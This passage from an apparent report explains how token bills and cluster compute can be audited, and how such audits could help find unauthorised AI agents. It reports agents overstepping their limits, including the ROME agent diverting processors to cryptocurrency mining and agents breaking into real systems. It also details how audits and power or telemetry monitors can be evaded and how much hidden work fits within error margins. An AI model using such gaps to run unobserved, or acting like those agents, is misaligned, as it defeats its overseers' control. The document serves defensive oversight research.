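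5. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with h(D) to get h(CD), combines that with h(AB), and checks that the answer equals the root.

If the provider had changed C after sending the root, the last step would fail. The auditor has read one block and cannot read the other three. Long traces are quick to check because doubling the length adds only one hash to each check. In CoIn, each hash at the bottom of the tree represents one token, so a trace of 12,500 tokens needs a tree with 16,384 places and 14 extra hashes per check.

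CoIn doesn't put the text itself in the tree. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text. The audit works as follows:

1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It converts every token and every block into embeddings, using a model that the auditor has chosen.
2. It builds the tree from these embeddings and sends the auditor the root.
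3. If a customer questions the bill, the auditor starts with 30% of the blocks and checks a tenth of the tokens in each against the root.
4. Two small neural networks score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the answer.
5. If the scores are high enough, the bill passes. Otherwise the auditor adds one block at a time, and flags the provider if the bill still hasn't passed when the blocks run out.

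The hash check catches a provider that claims more tokens than it committed to, and the scores are meant to catch filler. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated traces when they contained three fabricated tokens for every real one, which would quadruple the reasoning bill. When the provider forged only 10% of the tokens, detection fell to 40.1%.

A customer could make up for this by auditing more requests. If each audit has a 40.1% chance of catching an inflated trace, ten independent audits would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. But more audits would also produce more false alarms. The network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning includes dead ends barely related to the final answer. An auditor would therefore need to know how often an honest provider gets flagged.

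The provider also has to cooperate and give up some privacy. With 256-token blocks, an audit of an honest trace exposed the embeddings of 38% of the blocks on average. A language model asked to reconstruct the reasoning from what an audit exposes recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. A provider worried about distillation might still be unwilling to reveal that much.

### Predicting the length of hidden reasoning

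An auditor could check a reported token count without seeing the hidden text by estimating how much reasoning the answer should have taken. This is hard because the same model can use very different amounts of reasoning on the same prompt.

In 2025, Sun and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning from the lengths of the prompt and answer. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 25% of the true length. Accuracy was between 20% and 29% on four sets of tasks. When the networks only had to choose the right one of 9 to 12 length ranges, accuracy on the same tasks was between 22% and 44%.

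PALACE, the system that Wang and colleagues built, also takes into account what the prompt and answer are about:

1. The provider releases a sample of prompts, answers and full reasoning.
2. The auditor trains a small language model to predict the reasoning length. A prediction earns a reward of 1 minus its relative error, with a minimum of 0, so a guess that is 20% off earns 0.8.
3. The auditor trains a separate add-on for each subject, such as mathematics or medicine, and a classifier that picks the right add-on for each prompt.
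4. The customer submits a prompt, its answer and the reported count.
5. PALACE predicts the length and flags the request if the reported count is too far from the prediction. It also adds up the predictions over many requests.

The table compares the results. The PALACE column is for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues allowed an error of 33% instead of 25%.

| Tasks | Lengths only, within 25% (Sun and colleagues) | Lengths only, within 33% (Wang and colleagues) | PALACE, within 33% |
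|---|---|---|---|
| General | 19.9% | 67.9% | 88.4% |
| Mathematics | 26.8% | 27.1% | 63.8% |
| Coding | 29.3% | 45.0% | 58.4% |
| Medical | 20.5% | 45.0% | 59.7% |

PALACE is clearly more accurate than prediction from length alone, especially in mathematics, but it is off by more than a third on about four in ten coding and medical requests. A prediction counts as correct if it is within about a third of the true count. For a request that used 12,500 tokens, that means any prediction from about 8,400 to 16,600, so the audit can't reliably tell an honest report from one that is 20% too high.

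Totals over many requests are easier to predict because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. PALACE's totals were off by about 5% to 17%, while the simple length-only network's were off by only 1% to 2%. Wang and colleagues think the network had learned the typical values of each dataset. Its estimate might therefore be the better check on a monthly bill for a customer whose work resembles the training data, but it could be far off if the work changed.

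All of these results are for DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it. An auditor would need the provider to supply new data for each current model, and probably for each reasoning setting.

### Testing counts over many requests

Even if a customer can read all of the text, the token count can be in doubt, because a model can write the same words with different tokens. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, give the example of "Tangier, Morocco", which could be four tokens or seven. Their auditor tests whether a provider's counts are too high on average:

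1. The auditor sends a prompt and receives the text along with the tokens that the provider says the model used.
2. Using the model's own probabilities for each next token, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text.
3. The auditor subtracts the estimate from the reported count to get the excess, E.
4. A running score, M, starts at 1. After each output, the auditor multiplies M by 1 + λE, where λ is a small number that sets how strongly the score reacts.
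5. If M ever passes 20, the auditor flags the provider.

If the provider is honest, E averages zero, so the score M does not rise or fall on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. If λ is small enough to keep M from going negative, the chance that an honest provider's score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the audit runs.

If the provider overstates its counts, the score tends to grow exponentially. With λ = 0.07, the value the researchers used for a small Llama model, a steady excess of two tokens per output multiplies M by 1.14 each time, so M would pass 20 after 23 outputs. Real outputs vary, so detection can take longer.

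In simulations with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the auditor caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 outputs. It also audited an honest provider 150 times for each of three models and raised no false alarms. The test can also use old records, so it could still catch a provider that stopped overcharging before the audit.

Its main drawback is that the auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities. These are available for open models, but a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would have to grant special access. Velasco and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system if other checks are insufficient. The auditor also needs to see the text, so it can't check reasoning that the provider withholds.

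### The stand-in problem

In May 2026, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, argued that all three audits share a weakness. None of them measures the number of tokens the model generated. Each checks a stand-in for it, using evidence that the provider controls. The researchers played the part of a dishonest provider and measured how much they could inflate the figures without detection:

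| Audit | Stand-in that it checks | Evidence under the provider's control | Undetected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether the submitted reasoning is relevant | The submitted reasoning | 1,469% |
| PALACE | Whether the count fits the predicted length | The answers and the training data | 247% |
| Statistical auditor | Whether the counts are consistent overall | The reported counts | 50.85% |

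Inflation averaged 1,469% in the most permissive case, which would turn an accurate $100 bill for reasoning into about $1,569. The PALACE figure measures the increase in predicted length, because a higher prediction lets the provider report more tokens. The 50.85% is a net figure over 1,000 requests, and the auditor could read the full reasoning throughout.

These results limit what can be concluded from the earlier figures. CoIn's 94.7% was measured on kinds of fabrication its designers had anticipated, whereas Hoque and colleagues adapted their fabrications to the audit. They also found that the statistical auditor's estimates are too high on long reasoning text, so it is less sensitive there than in the original tests on chat prompts.

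Auditors can make cheating harder. When they chose CoIn's scoring network only after the provider had committed to its reasoning, the share of fabricated blocks that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. For PALACE, the auditor could use training data from an independent source. Hoque and colleagues think such measures are worthwhile but don't fully solve the problem, because a dishonest report can still resemble an honest one.

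Their tests don't suggest that any real provider behaves this way, and they don't rule out a better audit. An imperfect audit could still catch a billing error or a clumsy fraud. But when a customer suspects a capable provider of fraud, a pass from any of these three audits doesn't prove that the count is right.

### Tying the count to the computation

Hoque and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that would be harder for a provider to make up: attested hardware, cryptographic proofs of inference (running a trained model), and re-execution by a third party.

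Attested hardware has a protected area that, in principle, even the machine's owner can't tamper with, and the chip signs a statement of which program ran there. A small program in this area could count the tokens in each output and sign a receipt, which would settle disputes over the token count of visible text. It wouldn't settle disputes over hidden reasoning, because the provider could give the counting program text that the model never generated. To verify hidden reasoning, the model itself would have to run in the protected area or leave some other proof of its computation. Sun and colleagues put the loss of throughput from modern protected hardware at under 3%, but Hoque and colleagues regard the overhead at scale as an open question. Customers would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

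A cryptographic proof of inference would show that a particular model, given a particular input, produced a particular output. An auditor could check the proof without seeing the model's weights. Producing it is difficult because a model call involves a large amount of arithmetic, and the proof has to cover all of it.

In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) timed a much smaller proof that covers only the accounting. It took about 148 milliseconds to produce and 15 to check. For a request with eight model calls, producing the proofs immediately took 1.2 seconds. Waiting to produce them until someone asked for an audit cut the delay to under 9 milliseconds. These times don't include proving the model's computation, which would take far longer.

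The simplest method is re-execution, in which a third-party auditor with a copy of the model runs the request again and compares the results. Repeating the full generation costs about as much as the original call, so checking 1% of requests adds roughly 1% to the total cost. Checking could be cheaper if the provider hands over the original tokens, because the auditor can process them all at once in the prefill phase and see whether the model would plausibly have chosen them.

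Rerunning a model may not reproduce the original token count, because models usually pick tokens partly at random and a second answer may differ in length. To reproduce the original answer, the auditor needs the random numbers, exact settings and software from the original run. Even then, small differences in arithmetic between chips can change a token and everything after it. Without those records, an auditor can judge only whether a count is plausible. Rerunning the model also requires its weights, which companies guard closely.

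### Linking each charge to a call

All of this checks one call at a time, and a bill can be wrong even if every count on it is right. Suppose a user authorises two calls to draft and check a summary. The harness might add a third, or a gateway might charge for one call twice and leave out the other. TokenProv, the system that Du and colleagues built, is meant to catch such errors:

1. The user signs an authorisation that lists the permitted models, the maximum number of calls and a budget.
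2. The harness gives every call its own identifier.
3. Whenever a call passes from the harness to the gateway, or from the gateway to the provider, both sides sign a record of it.
4. The provider signs a receipt with the token counts and the charge.
5. An auditor matches the receipts one to one with the calls that the provider accepted, then recalculates the bill.

The gateway can't drop a call from the bill's records unnoticed, because the provider also holds a signed copy. In tests with five models of up to 14 billion parameters, this added 54–66 milliseconds to requests that typically took many seconds. The auditor rejected all 1,600 dishonest bills that the researchers submitted with valid signatures. A simpler system that checked the signatures and matched the receipts also rejected them all, so much of the protection may come from ordinary record-keeping.

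The signatures are weaker evidence when the parties collude. In one test, the harness and the gateway jointly hid a call, and the auditor accepted the records in all 500 trials. The speed tests also used receipts that the provider had signed but that included no proof that the model had done the work.

### What carries over to safety

Even an accurate count doesn't show what the computation was for. These audits are also poorly suited to most safety purposes because they are designed to catch counts that are too high, while an overseer worried about unauthorised agents needs to find computation that is missing from the record. CoIn can show that the reasoning in the tree matches what the provider committed to, but not that the model did no other reasoning. TokenProv is better suited to this because its signed records can expose an omitted call. However, it fails if every party that knows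 about the call stays silent, and a program that an agent runs on its own machine might never enter the system.

The hash tree could be more useful for safety than for billing. Suppose a provider hashed the full text of its agents' reasoning and sent each root to an outside auditor the same day. If an agent later broke into another company's servers, the auditor could ask for the reasoning and confirm that nobody had edited it since it was hashed. The auditor wouldn't need to read anything before then. This works only if the provider keeps the text, so it wouldn't help with customers who have zero data retention.

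CoIn's relevance scores might also reveal plans unrelated to the task. The network that produces them compares blocks of reasoning with the answer to detect reasoning that doesn't belong, so such a plan might score as badly as filler. Nobody has tested CoIn for this. It would probably miss a short plan, because it samples blocks and averages their scores, and it would also flag many dead ends from genuine attempts at the task. A monitor that can read the raw reasoning should do better.

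Token counts are harder to check when a provider runs its own agents. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the company running the agents also served the model, so no customer had a bill to question. An outside auditor trying to measure how much those agents had computed would have to start from the company's internal records or the machines that ran them.

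## Accounting for a whole cluster's compute

The machines give an auditor a fixed total to start from. A cluster of 20,000 AI chips has 480,000 chip-hours available each day, and everything the cluster computes has to use some of them. The developer or an inspector can subtract the known uses and see what is left. The figures in this example are invented:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available in one day | 480,000 |
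| Idle time | −60,000 |
| Training jobs | −170,000 |
| Recorded inference (running trained models) | −240,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 10,000 |

The remainder is 2.1% of the total, equivalent to 417 chips running all day. It could include compute used by a group of unauthorised agents, but it could also come from crashed jobs or errors in the other entries. A 5% error in the training entry alone would be 8,500 chip-hours.

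*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) introduced the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a cloud customer has used. The estimate is useful even if nobody knows what the customer was doing, because no single job can have used more than the customer's total. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues use the term more broadly, for a process in which an inspector estimates the total compute in a cluster and then checks that declared work accounts for nearly all of it.

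The comparison covers only chips the inspector knows about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines whether a national grid's electricity accounts could expose hidden data centres.

### Converting work into chip-hours

An inspector who doesn't trust the operator's records has to work out how many chip-hours a declared job should have taken. This depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic that it performs. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, hardware and software.

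One of their methods estimates the chip-hours a declared job needs by dividing its operations by the number a chip could do in an hour at an assumed utilisation. Suppose a training job needs 3.6 × 10²² operations and each chip has a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training, the job takes 20,000 chip-hours. If the chips actually ran at 40%, the job took 25,000, and an honest operator can't account for 5,000 of them. If the inspector assumes 40% and the chips reach 50%, the operator could use 5,000 chip-hours for undeclared work without this method revealing it.

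Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high utilisation, so that the operator can't gain hidden compute by being unusually efficient. The inspector could limit false alarms by helping honest operators reach the assumed figure.

Inference is easier to balance in tokens than in chip-hours. The developer can keep the same kind of ledger as a customer, using token counts from the servers that run the model instead of from a bill. A chip-hour balance would still help find programs that don't go through those servers.

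### What the measurements show

| Measurement | What it shows | Precision | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler and billing records | Which job or customer had each chip, and for how long | Good for hours assigned; doesn't show what ran | The operator or cloud provider |
| Counters built into the chips | Activity, memory use, power and temperature | Good enough to recognise ordinary training; worse for disguised work | The operator's software, unless the hardware protects the readings |
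| Power meters | Energy used and how it varies over time | Good for energy, poor for the amount of computation | Whoever installs the meter, which could be an inspector |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or out of the cluster | Depends on devices that still needed development in 2025 | The operator, or both sides if they approve the device |
| Inference logs | Tokens in each recorded call | Good for recorded calls; misses the rest | The operator |

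Scheduler records are the natural starting point. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the seconds they were active. The providers would check the result against the chip-hours they billed, then report to the US government or an accredited auditor twice a year. A developer that rents its chips could use the provider's billed hours as an independent total in its own compute accounting.

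A scheduler records what a chip was assigned to do. Alibaba's ROME agent diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining, but a scheduler would probably have counted them as part of a training job, leaving no compute unaccounted for.

### How much a power reading can rule out

An inspector can read a power meter without relying on the operator's software, but energy is a poor measure of computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100 chips varied by a factor of 13.5 depending on the number format, which determines how many bits represent each number. It also varied by a factor of almost 2 depending on the values of the numbers.

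The researchers calculate β, an upper limit on the hidden computation that a power reading can't exclude, as a share of the machine's declared capacity. If declared work uses a fraction h of that capacity, the energy reading gives:

β = h × (r₁ − r₂) / r₃ + b

Here r₁ and r₂ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, r₃ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and b allows for uncertainty about the power the machine uses for everything else. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of capacity. With the measured energies in picojoules, β is 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16.

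A β above 1 is possible because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. The calculation assumes that every condition favours the operator at once, which may not be possible on a real machine. But in a direct test, the researchers fit in hidden work equal to 41% of the machine's capacity.

More information lowers the limit. If the inspector can rerun the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, β falls to 0.34. It falls to 0.059 if the inspector can also assume that the hidden work resembles the language-model calculations in the study and that the chip stays warm throughout. No inspector can yet observe the clock speed independently, so both figures are goals for now.

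Even these figures come from a handful of chips. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from the chips' own counters and assumed a tolerance of ±5%, because Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100. They don't give a limit for a whole data centre, where many chips share power and cooling.

### The room inside a 1% error

Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet writes 10 billion tokens an hour, and the developer can measure the difference between that total and the tokens in its recorded calls to within 1% of the total, or 100 million tokens. An agent writing 50 tokens a second writes 180,000 an hour, so about 550 agents could go undetected within that margin.

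| Error | Tokens an hour | Room for agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 million | About 55 |
| 1% | 100 million | About 550 |
| 5.9% | 590 million | About 3,300 |

The last row uses the best power figure and treats 10 billion tokens an hour as the fleet's capacity. It is only a rough guide, because the power figure is for single chips under strong assumptions.

Real agents may write more slowly. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem for Anthropic averaged about 19 tokens a second each, or 70 million an hour in total, which would fit within the 1% error.

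Measuring for longer helps if each hour's error is independent of the others. The error in a 30-day total is then 1% divided by the square root of 720, or about 0.04%. Only about 20 agents could run all month within that error. But if the log always misses the same kind of call, the error is still 1% after a month.

A steady error can at least serve as a baseline. If the gap has been 0.8% for months and rises to 1.8%, the developer has to explain an additional 100 million tokens an hour. But the baseline would include any agents that were already running unobserved when the developer set it.

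An undeclared job that used a tenth of the fleet would be ten times the size of the error and hard to miss. Totals can therefore limit how large a hidden workload could be, but they can't rule out small ones. The small unauthorised deployments that METR considered plausible in early 2026 could easily be too small to find this way.

### Recognising the kind of work

An inspector could also check whether the chips are doing the kind of work the operator declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described this as achievable on cooperative clouds but noted that it had not been systematically tested against deliberate disguise. Researchers published several such tests later that year.

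In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, taken once a second, to classify whether a chip was training a model. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, but it wrongly labelled about 3% of other work, such as inference, as training. Its accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The results assume that the operator can't tamper with the readings, and preventing that would require new protections in the hardware.

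To avoid relying on the operator, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. It recognises training mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights. The classifier detected 48–88% of the hardest cases of disguised training, or at least 98% with an extra rule that looks for this dip.

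Both classifiers learn from examples of training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses ways to classify workloads. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that needs only recordings of permitted work and flags anything that looks different from them. On one H200 running a small model, it caught all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

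The false alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. During active inference, the true rate could be as high as six an hour. The monitor also depends on good recordings. When the recordings left out a type of permitted work, the monitor usually raised alarms almost constantly, which made the problem obvious. Corrupted recordings could make it miss training without raising any alarm, so Kimpson recommends regularly testing the monitor on work it should flag.

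All three studies used real chips, but the evidence for a whole data centre comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the cycle of calculation and communication that large training runs repeat about once a second. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate, using a power meter that takes at least two readings a second. Over a day, it detected at least 87% of runs using the strongest disguise they tried. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. Other machinery with a similar cycle could also trigger the detector.

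These tests are less useful for finding unauthorised agents, because they are designed to detect hidden training and an agent mostly does inference. If the agent uses the same model as the company's customers, its calls may look just like theirs on a power meter. Restricting the network has the same limitation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests grouping 128 chips with fast connections between them and a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would prevent the group from joining a large training run, but it would deliberately leave enough bandwidth for text.

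### Inspections and rules for counting

Early work on compute monitoring also concentrated on training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the model weights in their memory. The operator would keep a record of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and check that the saved weights matched a declared run. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

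Shavit calculated how many inspections this would take if an owner had 100,000 chips and inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,300 inspections a year. Catching one about 400 times larger would take only 60, because it would leave evidence on many more chips. Shavit acknowledged that the system couldn't cover small-scale training, and that operators would have to exempt some chips until someone found a reliable way to tell training from other work.

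Laws that depend on a compute threshold need rules about what to count. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that went into the final system.
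2. Leave out the cost of existing resources that anyone can use freely.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemised reports that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and rules regularly.

The first principle closes a loophole that Casper and colleagues illustrate with DeepSeek-V3. The model's widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, whose output helped train V3.

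Itemised reports and stated error margins would also help with a cluster balance, but the third principle would not. Excluding safety testing makes sense for a threshold, because developers shouldn't have to do less of it to stay under the limit. A cluster balance has to include that testing, since it uses chips like any other work. Several of the agents that broke into real systems in 2026 were taking part in security evaluations, which a developer might try to exclude under this principle.

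China already collects national compute statistics. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a system in which operators report every quarter and inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms. Provincial authorities also check electricity and network meters. The statistics convert different chips into a common measure of peak speed, so they measure a region's computing capacity but not what it was used for. An inspector could use figures like these for the first line of the balance, but would still need all the other lines.

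### Companies, assessors or treaties

A company looking for unauthorised agents in its own clusters has the best data and risks the least by using it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that leading AI companies probably already track compute meticulously to control costs and plan new capacity, and that the main difficulty is sorting it by purpose. The company can also combine the balance with controls that catch small workloads. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and that it had extended monitoring of its machines to show unexpected behaviour as it happens. However, a company's own balance, like its monitoring figures, can't reassure anyone who doubts the company.

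An outside assessor could check the balance against the original scheduler records. METR designed its pilot assessment to repeat periodically instead of following model releases. That schedule would suit a balance, because agents use compute between releases too. The company would have to disclose how it divides its chips between projects, which is information competitors would want. Casper and colleagues list this kind of security risk among the drawbacks of strict accounting.

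Treaties would need the strongest evidence, because a government might help hide a violation. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They suggest combining power sensors with security features in chips, network taps, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. When they wrote, many of the technical parts had not yet been built or tested against a determined opponent. Political demand may be growing, since Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinating the pace of AI development.

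Confidentiality is also hardest to protect here. To confirm what a declared job did, an inspector may have to rerun parts of it, which requires the operator's code, data and sometimes customers' prompts. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small cluster that both sides guard, and releasing only whether the operator complied. Inspectors could read meter logs on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue receipts for their work, so an operator could show that permitted jobs account for its data centres' full capacity without revealing the jobs.

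Storing prompts for these checks would conflict with zero data retention. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of inference, so the main objection is privacy. They suggest keeping a random sample, deleting it after a short period or letting large customers store their own records. They also warn that verification without proper limits could slow innovation and concentrate power.

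The case for using compute accounting to find unauthorised agents is strongest when companies do it themselves and outside assessors check it. A company's security team would need to investigate a 1% gap that a treaty inspector looking for a training run on thousands of chips could reasonably ignore. The security team can also inspect individual calls and programs, which a foreign inspector would rarely be allowed to see.

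A gap alone would seldom prove a violation. Baker and colleagues recommend first requesting clarification, then investigating the cluster or staff involved. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This would stop any hidden work on those chips, but stopping the legitimate work too could be expensive.
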